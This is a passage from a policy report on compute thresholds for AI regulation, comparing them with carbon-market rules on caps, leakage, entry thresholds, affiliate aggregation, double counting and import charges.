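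According to Faisal, Kaplan thinks loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. If so, a regulator could treat a very low loss as enough to bring a model under the law, but should not treat a high loss as evidence of safety. Kaplan wants to combine loss with a capability score after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) likewise argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that monitoring and AI's share of research deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

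### Four runs under different triggers

Suppose a large company trains a leading model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a second model with 4 × 10²⁵. A start-up with little revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶, and a small laboratory uses the newest methods to train one with 8 × 10²⁴. All four models are at least as capable as last year's best. The largest training run in the world uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and only the large company spends more than $1 billion a year on research.

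| Trigger | Large company, 3 × 10²⁶ | Large company, 4 × 10²⁵ | Start-up, 2 × 10²⁶ | Small laboratory, 8 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁶ | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Above a tenth of the largest run | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Above 10²⁶ and $500 million in revenue | Yes | No | No | No |
| Developer spends over $1 billion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Developer has any run above 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
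| As capable as last year's best models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the capability test covers the small laboratory, and only after training, provided the test is accurate and somebody runs it. A regulator cannot request a test from a laboratory it doesn't know about, so a capability trigger also needs a way to find models. The obvious way is to require notices above a low compute threshold, which in this case would have to be below 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

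### A low threshold for notices and a higher one for costly duties

The simple formula T = K / Δh gives a different threshold for each duty, because duties differ in cost. For example, if a full safety programme costs $5 million per run and prevents $1 million of harm per unit, it should start at 5 units. If a short notice costs $50,000, including the official's time, and prevents $50,000 of harm per unit by helping the regulator spot problems, it should start at 1 unit, or 10²⁵ FLOP. The notice is worth requiring for smaller runs even though it prevents much less harm.

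A low threshold for notices also gives the regulator more time. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a notice threshold ten times lower than the main one will keep covering models of a given capability for about 15 months after they drop below the main threshold. A threshold a hundred times lower will cover them for about 31 months. During that time, the regulator can test some of the models and decide whether to lower the main threshold.

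Developers have little reason to shrink a run to avoid filing a short form. They may still shrink one to avoid the safety programme, but the regulator would see notices clustered just below the higher threshold and could investigate. The regulator would also learn the size of the largest run, at least among developers that obey the law, and it needs that figure to set a relative threshold.

The main objection is that the number of notices would grow each year as more developers passed the low threshold. A small office could leave the notices unread or fail to protect the commercial secrets in them. A form that asks only for the developer's name, the estimated compute, the expected completion date and a contact person would limit both problems. Some developers will also fear that a duty to notify will lead to heavier duties. They may be right, since one purpose of the notices is to show whether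 heavier duties are needed.

None of the five laws in force has this structure. In the EU, the duty to notify and the heavy duties both start at 10²⁵ FLOP, and in the three US states even the light duties start above 10²⁶. A state could add a notice requirement starting at 10²⁵, which developers selling in Europe already have to track.

Fees can rise more gradually than other duties. Dharmapala and colleagues find that a government that taxes every firm in an industry should charge each one a fee equal to the cost of administering that firm's taxes. New York will charge large frontier developers to fund its new office. It could reduce the jump in fees at the threshold by charging only for compute above it, much as *Threshold-based-exemption in environmental regulation and firms dynamics* considers a carbon price that firms pay only on emissions above an exempt amount. A safety framework requirement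 can't be phased in this way because a developer either has a framework or doesn't.

### Who can change the threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that policymakers provide ways to update threshold values and to replace the measures themselves. The existing laws differ greatly in how easily officials can do either.

| Law | Who can change the threshold | Main difficulty |
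|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Political pressure on the Commission |
| California SB 53 | The Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Slow, and the Legislature can ignore the advice |
| South Korea's decree | The government | A new government can reverse it |
| Former US executive order | The Commerce Department, under the president's order | The next president revoked the order |

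The EU's procedure is the most flexible of those in force. Article 51 names algorithmic improvements as a reason to change the threshold and lets the Commission add other indicators, such as benchmarks. While a change is pending, the Commission can still designate individual models.

California's procedure is much slower. If the Legislature adopted the Department of Technology's first recommendations in autumn 2027, the change might take effect on 1 January 2028, as SB 53 took effect in the January after it passed. By then, a year of sixfold progress would have reduced the compute needed for a given capability from 10²⁶ to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Legislators have a good reason to keep the decision, because a threshold determines who must obey the law and elected representatives are more accountable than a technical agency. They can also act quickly, as New York's did when they amended the RAISE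 Act within about three months.

A legislature could keep control and still avoid the delay by writing a schedule into the law. The threshold might fall by half each year unless an agency published reasons to stop it. Developers could then plan several years ahead, but the schedule could be based on a bad forecast. Over three years, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 216 if progress is sixfold a year, and by a factor of 27 if it is threefold. Halving the threshold each year would lower it by a factor of only 8, which is too slow in either case but less likely than a faster schedule to cover many harmless models by mistake. An agency that received notices could check the schedule against actual models each year.

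If each government updates its threshold separately, the differences between the laws could grow. Today the EU's systemic-risk threshold is a tenth of the American one. If the Commission lowered it to 3 × 10²⁴ and the states kept theirs, the American threshold would be 33 times as high as the EU's, and more models would be covered only by European law.

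## Carbon markets: what happens when caps and other policies overlap

None of the AI laws in force caps developers' combined compute, but some proposals would. The EU has capped carbon emissions in this way since 2005, and economists have studied what happens when a country or state adds its own stricter policy under a shared cap.

### Cap-and-trade and the waterbed effect

In a cap-and-trade system, a government limits total emissions for a period and auctions or gives away one allowance for each tonne under the limit. Companies must hand in an allowance for every tonne they emit or pay a heavy penalty. A company that can cut emissions cheaply will do so and sell its spare allowances to one that can't, so trading determines where the cuts happen. Trading systems now cover about a quarter of global emissions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Beyond Cap and Trade*.

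Suppose the cap is 100 tonnes and companies use all of it. One country then closes a coal plant, which cuts its emissions by 10 tonnes. The plant's owner no longer needs 10 of its allowances and sells them. The price falls until companies in other countries buy the allowances and emit 10 tonnes more, so the total is still 100 tonnes. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one side of a waterbed makes the other side rise.

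### The net effect of an overlapping policy

Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2019), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, derive a formula for what a local policy achieves inside a larger carbon-pricing system:

change in total emissions = (1 − L) × (1 − W) × local change.

L is leakage within the system, the share of the local cut that reappears elsewhere because production moves, even if the allowance price stays the same. If a country closes a coal plant and imports electricity instead, the foreign power stations emit more. W is the waterbed share, the share of the remaining cut that companies undo by emitting more when the allowance price falls.

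With L = 0.3 and W = 0.8, leakage offsets 3 tonnes of a 10-tonne local cut. The waterbed effect offsets 5.6 of the remaining 7 tonnes, leaving a net reduction of 1.4 tonnes, or 0.14 tonnes per tonne cut locally.

Under a fixed cap W is 1, so the policy achieves nothing whatever the leakage. Under a carbon tax W is 0, because the tax rate doesn't fall when one country emits less. Many real systems are in between, because the number of allowances depends partly on their price. Suppose that for each euro the price falls, companies want to emit *d* more tonnes and the government issues *s* fewer allowances. Then

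W = d / (d + s).

If *d* is 4 and *s* is 1, W is 0.8. In the example, the price falls by €1.40, companies emit 5.6 tonnes more, and the government issues 1.4 fewer allowances.

In the joint market of California and Québec, the supply of allowances adjusts to demand at certain fixed prices. Perino and colleagues cite an estimate that the market had an 83 per cent chance of being at one of these prices by 2030. A small local policy would face no waterbed effect in that case and a complete one otherwise, so the expected W is 0.17.

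L depends on the kind of policy. A policy that bans local production or makes it more expensive increases imports, so L is positive. In one model, a Dutch minimum carbon price for power stations cut Dutch emissions by 26 million tonnes in 2030, but EU emissions by only 4 million before any waterbed effect, which makes L about 0.85. If the imports are much dirtier than the production they replace, L can exceed 1, and the policy then raises total emissions. By contrast, support for renewable energy lowers the price of electricity and displaces fossil-fuel power in neighbouring countries as well as at home, so L is negative.

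### How the EU changed the waterbed effect

Until 2018 the EU's cap was fixed and W was 1. A reform that year let the EU's Market Stability Reserve shrink the cap. If companies hold more than 833 million unused allowances at the end of a year, the EU auctions fewer over a later 12-month period and puts the difference in the reserve. Since 2023 the EU has cancelled whatever the reserve holds above a limit. So when a country closes a coal plant, some of the spare allowances never reach another polluter.

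Suppose a national policy leaves companies with 100 extra unused allowances in 2025, and the reserve removes 12 per cent of those remaining each year until 2030. After five years, 100 × 0.88⁵ ≈ 53 are left for other companies to use. The EU eventually cancels the other 47, so W is 0.53. Perino and colleagues estimate that W is only 0.21 for a cut made in 2020. The reserve had more years to remove those allowances, and in some years it removed a larger share. For a cut made in 2030, when they assumed the reserve would stop taking in allowances, W is 1 again.

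The table applies these values to several policies. The last one is hypothetical.

| Policy | L | Total saving per tonne cut locally in 2020 | Same in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German support for renewable energy | −0.50 | 1.19 | 0.71 |
| Dutch tax on flights | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| German coal phase-out | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Dutch minimum carbon price | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Minimum carbon price with very dirty imports | 1.33 | −0.26 | −0.16 |

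These estimates are rough because they combine leakage figures from studies with different methods and use rules that the EU has since amended. But the differences between policies are still large enough to matter. Two countries could each report a cut of a million tonnes, and one might have reduced the EU's emissions ten times as much as the other.

The figures also leave out the effect of announcing a policy early. If Germany announces today that it will close its coal plants in 15 years, companies expect allowances to be cheaper in future. The price falls at once, and companies emit more now and save fewer allowances, so the reserve removes fewer. W can exceed 1 in this case, so a policy that cuts local emissions can raise total emissions.

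In 2026 the European Commission proposed suspending cancellation indefinitely (Kefeli, 2026, *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold*). The EU had by then cancelled more than three billion allowances. Without cancellation, the reserve could later return withheld allowances to the market, and W would move back towards 1. Under a provisional deal reached on 20 October, the EU will keep cancelling allowances but raise the limit on the reserve from 400 million to 700 million. National policies can still shrink the cap, but only while the reserve would otherwise hold more than 700 million allowances.

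### Car standards inside car standards

A national rule can produce a waterbed effect without a cap or a market, if each company may average its results across the country. Suppose a federal rule lets a manufacturer's new cars use an average of 4 gallons of petrol per 100 miles. The manufacturer sells half its cars in states that lower the limit to 3.5. Its cars in the other states can then average 4.5 gallons, and its national average will still be 4.

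Fourteen US states planned limits of this kind in the 2000s, known as the Pavley limits after the California legislator who sponsored the first. *Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2009) simulates the US car market year by year from 2009 to 2020 to predict the limits' effect. In the model, seven groups of manufacturers set prices and fuel economy to maximise profits within the federal and state limits. Households choose among new and used cars of different makes, sizes and ages, and scrap fewer old cars when used cars become more valuable. The main case assumes that the adopting states make up 41.5 per cent of the market.

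With a constant state limit of 24.4 miles per gallon, extra petrol use elsewhere offset about 80 per cent of the petrol saved by new cars in the adopting states in the first year. New cars in the other states accounted for 71 percentage points of this, and used cars for another nine, because more expensive new cars led people to keep old ones longer. When Goulder and colleagues used the states' actual plan, with limits that tightened over time, this leakage started near 80 per cent and was still above 70 per cent in 2020. Goulder and Stavins (2011), in *Challenges from State-Federal Interactions in US Climate Change Policy*, give slightly lower figures from the same research, 65 per cent through new cars and 5 per cent through used ones.

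In the model, the state limits encouraged manufacturers to invent more efficient engines, but the federal average cancelled most of the benefit to the rest of the country. A better engine made the federal standard easier to meet, so manufacturers sold more large cars in the other states. The leakage rate was lower, about 55 per cent, under a much tighter state limit of 30 miles per gallon, because some manufacturers were then doing better than the federal standard required and had no reason to offset further savings.

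Nobody could test these predictions, because in May 2009 the Obama administration agreed to tighten the federal standard to match the first phase of the state limits, and the states dropped that phase. The percentages depend on assumptions about what drivers will buy and what better engines cost, but the main mechanism requires only that the federal standard constrains manufacturers and that they can average across states. The model estimated that each gallon saved by the state limits would cost about 72 per cent more than one saved by an equivalent tightening of the federal standard.

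### When a stricter state policy adds something

Goulder and Stavins (2012), in *Interactions between State and Federal Climate Change Policies*, find that a stricter state policy does not reduce national emissions when two conditions hold. The state policy must lead companies to do more than the federal rule requires, and the federal rule must let them offset the difference in other states. If either condition fails, the state policy can reduce the national total.

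The second condition fails under a federal carbon tax, or if every factory has to meet a standard by itself. It also partly fails if the federal government sells extra allowances to keep their price below a ceiling. Suppose the cap is 100 tonnes and the government would have to sell 6 extra allowances at the ceiling price. If a state cuts 10 tonnes, the government no longer needs to sell those 6, so total emissions fall from 106 tonnes to 100. The other 4 tonnes of cuts free up allowances, which lowers the price below the ceiling, and companies elsewhere use them to emit 4 tonnes more.

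A state can also regulate sources that the federal cap leaves out. A cut in emissions there frees no federal allowances.

Where both conditions hold, a stricter state cap raises costs without reducing total emissions. Companies in the state need both a state and a federal allowance for each tonne they emit. If these cost $20 and $25, the companies will pay up to $45 to avoid emitting a tonne, while companies elsewhere will pay only up to $25. The country could reach the same total more cheaply by making more of the cuts outside the state.

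Goulder and Stavins still see some good reasons for state action. States can try out policies that the federal government may later adopt, and they can push it to act, as the Pavley states did. OpenAI's support for "reverse federalism" in AI rests on a similar hope. But these benefits come from changing the federal rule, and until it changes, the state policy by itself may achieve very little.

### Why today's AI laws have no waterbed effect

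Because today's AI laws set no overall cap, W is 0. If the cost of Illinois's audits led a company to train a smaller model, no other company would gain permission to train a larger one. Developers also cannot average their safety work across models or states, so thorough testing of one model does not excuse poor testing of another. A stricter AI law therefore keeps its full effect, except on any training that moves out of its reach.

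A shortage of chips could still produce a similar effect. Perino and colleagues point out that a fixed stock of fuel works like a fixed cap, because fuel that one country leaves unused is available to others. The supply of chips would be nearly fixed at first, because factories take time to change their output. If one government restricted large training runs, its developers would need fewer chips, the price would fall, and developers elsewhere could buy or rent more. In the formula for W, *s* would start close to zero and grow as manufacturers adjusted production. Some of the spare chips would go to inference or other work, so training elsewhere would rise by less than the restriction had cut.

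### Proposals for compute permits

Tradable permits for training would directly introduce the waterbed effect. Christoph proposes a cap on the total compute of high-stakes training runs in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 World Economic Forum article. Developers would trade permits, and the number they needed would depend on risk as well as compute. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, with lower multipliers for better safeguards. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system.

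The multiplier gives developers a financial reason to invest in safety, but it also creates a waterbed effect for safety. Suppose there are 100 permits, and a developer with a multiplier of 1 uses 20 of them for a 20-unit training run. It improves its safeguards, and the evaluators lower its multiplier to 0.5. It now needs only 10 permits and sells the other 10 to a developer with a multiplier of 1, which uses 10 more units of compute. Total compute rises from 100 to 110 units. If the multipliers measure risk accurately, total risk does not change.

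Existing laws would have the same problem under such a system. If the EU's systemic-risk duties made some models safer, the developers of those models would need fewer permits, and other developers could use the freed permits to take more risk. Unless the regulator lowered the cap as safeguards improved, the public would gain only cheaper compliance.

*AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi's January 2026 proposal for consumer inference only, includes a mathematical model. It shows that a company uses less computation if each operation also uses up an allowance that it could have sold. In the simplest version, a company that pays *a* for each unit of computation and *b* for the allowance uses

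x = 1 / √(a + b).

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 3, the company uses half a unit, compared with a full unit if allowances were free. The model takes the allowance price as given, so it leaves out the waterbed effect. Suppose two such companies share a fixed cap of one unit, and a state limits one of them to a third of a unit. The allowance price drops from 3 to 1.25, and the other company increases its use to two-thirds of a unit, so total computation does not change.

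The actual proposal is looser than a fixed cap. Each company would receive free allowances in proportion to the number of operations it runs multiplied by a benchmark for electricity use per operation. Because allowances would rise with computation, the scheme would mainly limit electricity per operation, much as the federal car standard limits petrol per mile. If a state required its data centres to be more efficient than the benchmark, their owners could sell the spare allowances to less efficient companies elsewhere.

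### A shared compute cap with a stricter state limit

Suppose several governments agree to cap large training runs at 100 units a year, where one unit is 10²⁵ FLOP, and issue 100 tradable permits. Developers in one state use 40 units, and developers elsewhere use 60. The state then limits its own developers to 30 units in total. Three of the 10 units they give up would move elsewhere even if the permit price stayed the same, so L is 0.3. The table shows the results under different shared rules.

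| Shared rule | Units in the state | Units elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap, before the state limit | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Fixed cap | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Cap, with regulators cancelling a fifth of the net spare permits | 30 | 68.6 | 98.6 |
| Fixed fee per unit and no cap | 30 | 63 | 93 |
| Fixed cap, with four permits for every three units in the state | 30 | 60 | 90 |

Under the fixed cap, the state's limit only moves compute elsewhere. Cancelling a fifth of the spare permits lowers W to 0.8, so the state's cut of 10 units reduces the total by 1.4. With a fee, W is 0 and only leakage offsets the cut.

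The last row adapts a remedy that Goulder and Stavins describe for carbon. The state makes its developers hand in more permits than they would need elsewhere, so their 30 units use up 40 permits and leave 60 for everyone else. The state can do this without persuading the other governments to change the cap, but its developers would bear the extra cost and might move their training out of the state.

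Under an ordinary cap, rules about how developers train, such as security requirements, would not free permits for others, because a developer that protects its model weights better still needs just as many. Under Christoph's system they might, because better security could lower a developer's risk multiplier and so the number of permits it needs.

### Where the comparison with carbon fails

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever power station emits it, so a regulator can concentrate on the total. With AI, one training run can matter by itself. In the example, developers outside the state use 70 units after the state sets its limit. They could use them for 70 small runs, or one company could buy all the permits and train a model larger than any before. The total is 100 units either way, but the second case would be much more worrying to someone concerned about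 a single very dangerous model.

Trade could make the second outcome more likely, because permits go to whoever will pay the most. Christoph sees this as an advantage because scarce compute would go to its most valuable uses. But the company that values permits most may be the one closest to a dangerous capability. If the state's developers had planned four runs of 10 units each, the state's limit could stop one of them, and a company elsewhere could buy the freed permits to expand a run from 30 units to 40. Total compute would stay the same, but the largest run would be a third bigger.

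Timing matters more for compute than for carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet about as much if a company emits it two years later. But if training methods become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a compute permit saved for two years would allow as much effective training as 36 permits used today. Letting companies save permits makes carbon markets more stable, but it would steadily weaken a compute cap. Even without saving, governments would have to lower the cap each year to keep it equally strict.

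The comparison fits Bornstein and Bedi's aims better, because they want to reduce AI's electricity use and emissions, which do add up across companies.

Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and would combine permits with evaluations and incident reporting. For training, governments would also need a ceiling on the size of each run. Such a ceiling has no waterbed effect, because if one state lowered its ceiling from 50 units to 30, developers elsewhere would still be limited to 50, however many permits they could buy.

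## Carbon markets: entry thresholds, leakage and double counting

A carbon market also needs rules on which companies it covers, whether fuel suppliers or fuel users must hand in allowances, and how to treat emissions outside its borders. Governments need such rules whether or not they set a cap, so experience with them applies more directly to today's AI laws than the waterbed effect does.

### Entry thresholds

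The EU's carbon market covers a site if its boilers, turbines and other fuel-burning units have a combined heat input capacity of more than 20 megawatts, regardless of how much fuel they actually burn. California's covers a site that emits at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in a year.

A 20-megawatt gas boiler that ran all year would emit about 32,000 tonnes, so the two thresholds are fairly close for equipment in constant use. A slightly larger backup boiler that ran for 30 days would emit about 3,000 tonnes, and only the EU rule would cover it.

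The AI laws resemble California's rule because they count the operations a developer actually performs. A capacity rule would apply to any data centre with more than a set number of chips. Inspectors could check chip counts more easily, but the rule would also cover data centres that only run finished models.

*Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* (Oumarou, 2024) found that 40 per cent of firms in data from California's carbon market qualified for an exemption. After the rules took effect, firms' emissions clustered near the exemption threshold, which suggests that some firms limited their emissions to avoid the cost. The wider economic damage seems small, since Oumarou estimates that removing the exemption would raise productivity by 0.2 per cent.

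Sneeringer and Key (2011) found similar avoidance among US livestock farms, whose environmental duties also depend on size. It came mainly from new farms that opened just below the threshold. This is a worrying precedent for AI, because a developer can choose the size of each new training run.

Firms may also grow to pass a threshold if passing it brings a reward. *Energy Tax Exemptions and Industrial Production* studied German factories that could become exempt from an electricity tax. Exempt factories used more electricity, and the effect was considerably larger when passing a threshold brought a tax break on electricity they would have used anyway. An AI law that protected covered developers from lawsuits could likewise give developers a reason to report larger training runs.

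### Adding up sites and affiliates

A company can also stay below a threshold by dividing its activity into smaller parts. The European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) therefore added together the capacities of similar activities that one operator carried out in the same installation or on the same site. A later amendment required regulators to add the heat inputs of all the fuel-burning units in an installation, so a site with three 8-megawatt boilers counts as 24 megawatts and is covered.

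The rule ignores units below 3 megawatts, so a site with eight 2.9-megawatt boilers isn't covered, even though they total more than 23 megawatts. It also doesn't combine distant sites, so if a company has 12 megawatts in one city and 12 in another, neither site is covered.

A Chinese energy programme shows what can happen when a government regulates some of a group's companies and not others. The Top 1,000 programme, announced in 2006, covered 1,008 industrial firms that had each used energy equal to more than 180,000 tonnes of coal in 2004. In practice, officials gave each firm an energy quota. *Regulating Conglomerates* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares these firms with other large energy users that the government regulated only after 2011. The regulated firms' energy use fell by 13 to 16 per cent relative to the others because they produced less, and their efficiency did not measurably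 improve.

Chen and colleagues then used ownership records to find unregulated firms in the same groups as the regulated firms, counting stakes of at least 25 per cent. Output at these affiliates rose by about 12 per cent compared with similar firms outside the groups. It rose only at affiliates in the same narrow industry as the regulated firm, which suggests that the groups were moving production between their companies. On average, a regulated firm had about 2.45 affiliates in its industry, each about a fifth of its size. A 12 per cent rise at all of them would replace nearly 6 per cent of the regulated firm's output. One of the study's estimates is that a regulated firm's output fell by 14.5 per cent, in which case the affiliates would replace about 40 per cent of the loss.

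Officials had assessed only the regulated firms and judged the programme a success, so the government expanded it. In Chen and colleagues' model, which also includes extra production by unrelated competitors, the programme reduced total energy use by only 4 per cent. An AI regulator that sees only the training runs in its own register could overestimate its success in the same way.

The amount of production that moves varies greatly. *Intrafirm Leakage* found that US companies with some plants under strict ozone rules offset all the emission cuts at those plants by emitting more at their other plants or moving plants to less regulated areas. By contrast, research that Chen and colleagues cite found no such shift from French firms in the EU's carbon market to unregulated firms.

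In Chen and colleagues' model, regulating whole corporate groups would have saved 10 per cent more energy at the same economic cost. The equivalent for AI would be to add up the training compute of a developer and its affiliates. If three companies under one owner each trained a general-purpose model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the group would have used 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but none of the companies would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in the US state laws. Those laws add up affiliates' revenue but not the compute used for their separate models.

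Adding up a company's training runs works better for company-wide duties than for tests of an individual model, because three models trained with 8 units of compute each are not as capable as one trained with 24. The rule would also need an ownership threshold. If this were 25 per cent, like Chen and colleagues', a cloud company that owned 30 per cent of two competing start-ups would have to count both start-ups' runs, even if it controlled neither.

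China chose which firms to cover based on their energy use two years earlier, so no firm could escape by shrinking. An AI law could similarly cover developers based on training runs they finished before lawmakers announced it. But China kept the same list for five years, and a five-year-old list of AI developers would miss many new ones.

### Regulating suppliers or users

A government can collect a carbon charge from companies that burn fuel or from those that supply it. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009), in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, calculated that the United States could cover about 80 per cent of its greenhouse gas emissions by collecting a tax at fewer than 3,000 points. The country had 247 million registered vehicles but only 146 oil refineries. It also had 1,438 coal mines, and its 500 largest gas operators produced more than 93 per cent of its natural gas. Those refineries, mines and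 operators add up to 2,084 collection points, and the government would also collect the tax where fuel enters the country.

This works because a given amount of fuel releases the same carbon whoever burns it. The main exception is fuel that nobody burns, such as oil used in asphalt, for which Metcalf and Weisbach would give a tax credit. They would extend the tax to further sources as long as the benefit of including each one exceeded the cost of administering it. They estimate that the tax could cover almost 90 per cent of emissions at a modest extra cost.

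No single collection point covers everything. Taxing gas-processing plants instead of gas operators would cover gas from small operators, but some gas enters pipelines without passing through a processing plant. To cover that gas, the government would also have to charge its producers.

The equivalent for AI would be to regulate the companies that sell chips or rent out computing power. But a regulator can infer much less about training from chip sales than about emissions from fuel sales, because a chip seller's records can show who is able to do a large training run but not who has done one. In a year, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40 per cent of their peak speed perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Their owner could use them to do one run above the state thresholds, to do a hundred small runs, or to answer customers' questions with a finished model.

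A cloud company knows more, because it can see how many chips a customer uses together and for how long, but it still may not know whether the customer is training a model. A customer can also split a training run between two cloud companies, or avoid cloud companies by buying its own chips.

### When two companies answer for the same fuel

Governments that regulate both fuel suppliers and fuel users can charge twice for the same emissions. *Scope Expansion of ETS* (Laroche-Theune, Wildgrube and Olarte, 2026), a paper for the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), considers a carbon market that covers factories and then expands to fuel suppliers. The suppliers pass on their costs in the price of gas, so a factory that already hands in allowances for burning the gas pays twice, which puts it at a disadvantage against competitors elsewhere. The government's emissions total is also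 too high, so it may issue too many allowances.

Laroche-Theune and colleagues recommend that the law make one company primarily responsible for each source of emissions. The other company can then deduct those emissions from its report or claim compensation. They accept that governments sometimes charge twice on purpose, for example to strengthen the price signal, but think double charging is generally best avoided.

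Québec faced double counting when it added fuel suppliers to its carbon market in 2015. A factory that already pays a carbon price on some of its fuel use gives its supplier a signed statement of how much fuel it bought for that use. The supplier doesn't have to pay the carbon price on that fuel but still reports the sale, so officials can compare its figures with the factory's.

The EU is creating a second carbon market for suppliers of fuel to buildings, road transport and smaller industry. It kept this market separate from the first because, as Laroche-Theune and colleagues explain, prices in a combined market would have been too uncertain. Suppliers count only the emissions from fuel that goes to users in the second market, so that the same fuel is not charged for in both. If a supplier sells gas that will release 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a steelworks in the first market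 burns 70 per cent of it, the supplier is responsible for only 30,000 tonnes. Where the two markets still overlap, EU law provides for compensation.

An error in that share can create an overlap or a gap. If the supplier doesn't know about the steelworks and reports all 100,000 tonnes, the total across the two markets is 170,000. If the supplier deducts 70,000 tonnes but the steelworks burns only 50,000 tonnes' worth, 20,000 tonnes aren't counted in either market.

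Similar errors could occur if AI regulators required reports from both cloud companies and developers. Suppose a developer trains a model with 14 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using 8 × 10²⁵ from one cloud company and 6 × 10²⁵ from another. Neither cloud company sees a run above 10²⁶ FLOP. If all three companies report and a regulator adds up their figures, the total is 28 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the actual amount. The developer could prevent this double counting by giving both cloud companies the same run number to put on their reports, so the regulator could see that their figures add up to the developer's total.

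Both reports would still be useful because the regulator could check the developer's against the cloud company's, whereas a second charge for the same tonne of carbon only costs the factory money. Duties more expensive than reporting, such as testing the model, should fall on the developer alone, because the cloud company usually has no access to it.

### Different reporting rules

Reports are hard to compare if each kind of company measures something different. A fuel supplier mainly needs to know how much fuel it sold and its carbon content, while a factory may have to monitor its equipment continuously. Laroche-Theune and colleagues advise against requiring both to use the same method. For markets that cover several gases, they recommend measuring each gas with a method that suits it, while keeping reporting periods common and standards of accuracy and verification comparable.

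The same approach would suit training compute. A cloud company could report chip-hours and the developer could report operations, on a shared form that also included the run number, the dates and the likely error. The regulator could then compare the two estimates.

Regulators can often use records that already exist. New Zealand had required landfills to install weighbridges so that it could collect a waste levy. When landfills joined its carbon market in 2013, the government estimated their emissions by multiplying the weight of the waste by a standard factor. Regulators could similarly use cloud companies' bills to estimate the compute used to train AI models.

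Governments can also require reports before they impose other duties. The EU created a monitoring system for ships in 2015 and added shipping to its carbon market only in 2024. The reports gave the EU data on actual emissions for setting the cap. Shipping companies had to hand in allowances for 40 per cent of their emissions in the first round and 70 per cent in the next, before the full requirement applied. An AI regulator could collect compute figures for a year before setting the threshold for an expensive duty. But nine years of preparation would be far too long, because developers' methods improve several-fold every year.

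### Leakage across a regional border

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) is a carbon market for power stations in several north-eastern US states. Power lines connect these states to others with no carbon price, so electricity companies can import power instead of generating it at home. *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) used detailed data on generation and transmission, and concluded that RGGI had reduced coal-fired generation in the member states and increased generation from efficient gas-fired plants in the surrounding regions, even though the cost of complying was low.

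When production moves outside a carbon market, only some of the emissions may move with it. Suppose a coal plant in an RGGI member state emits 1 tonne per megawatt-hour and a gas plant outside RGGI emits 0.4 tonnes. If the gas plant replaces 10 megawatt-hours from the coal plant, emissions fall by 10 tonnes inside RGGI and rise by 4 tonnes outside, so the rise offsets 40 per cent of the fall.

The net effect of RGGI is less certain. A study that Munasib co-wrote used a weighted mix of other states to estimate what would have happened without RGGI. It found that emissions from coal-fired electricity fell but that total emissions from the electricity sector did not. It also found some evidence of leakage to neighbouring states. Both studies support the finding that coal power declined, but that is weak evidence that total emissions fell.

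Plants outside RGGI gained business when plants inside it became more expensive to run, without any plant having to move. Similarly, an AI developer could stay where it was and follow the law while its customers switched to a cheaper model from an unregulated competitor. Regulators who watch only for companies moving their data centres would miss this.

### Charging for imports

California tries to prevent leakage by requiring electricity importers to hand in allowances for the emissions from generating the power they bring into the state. If the importer can identify the power station, it uses that station's emissions. Otherwise it uses a standard figure of 0.428 tonnes per megawatt-hour, close to the emissions of an efficient gas plant.

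The standard figure makes some imports look cleaner than they are. A coal plant that emits 1 tonne per megawatt-hour appears to emit less than half as much if the importer reports the source as unknown. Setting the figure high works better because it gives importers of clean power a reason to identify the source.

Metcalf and Weisbach propose a similar system for goods from countries without a carbon tax. The government would presume that a product's emissions matched the average in either the exporting or the importing country, and each company could prove that its own were lower. Goods from countries with an adequate carbon tax would be exempt, since the producer has already paid at home.

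California's rule has another weakness, known as resource shuffling. A utility in another state that sells coal power to California and hydroelectric power to its local customers can swap the two. California's recorded emissions then fall, even though both power stations run as before. The state bans such swaps, but officials can find them hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in who buys power from whom.

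A state's import rule carries the same constitutional risk as a state AI law that applies to developers outside the state. Welton, then a legal fellow at Columbia, thought the benefits of cutting greenhouse gases were large enough to justify a reasonable burden on businesses in other states.

The EU's AI Act already works somewhat like an import rule, because it covers models offered in the EU wherever they were trained. A rule tied only to the place of training would leave local developers competing with unregulated imports.

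But developers can also shuffle models. A company could offer a thoroughly tested model in the EU and a more capable, barely tested one everywhere else. Every model on the European market would then meet the rules, while the more dangerous model remained in use elsewhere. If someone outside Europe used it for a cyberattack, the victims might still be European. An import rule is therefore better at protecting a market's own customers and fair competition than at reducing risks that cross borders.

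Metcalf and Weisbach's presumption would help with models whose training compute is secret. A regulator could presume that a highly capable model had exceeded the threshold unless its developer showed otherwise. This would give the developer a reason to disclose its records, whereas outsiders who suspect a company now have to guess how much compute it used. But the presumption would sometimes be wrong about an efficient developer, which would have to reveal commercially valuable information to rebut it.

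### Double issuance, use and claiming

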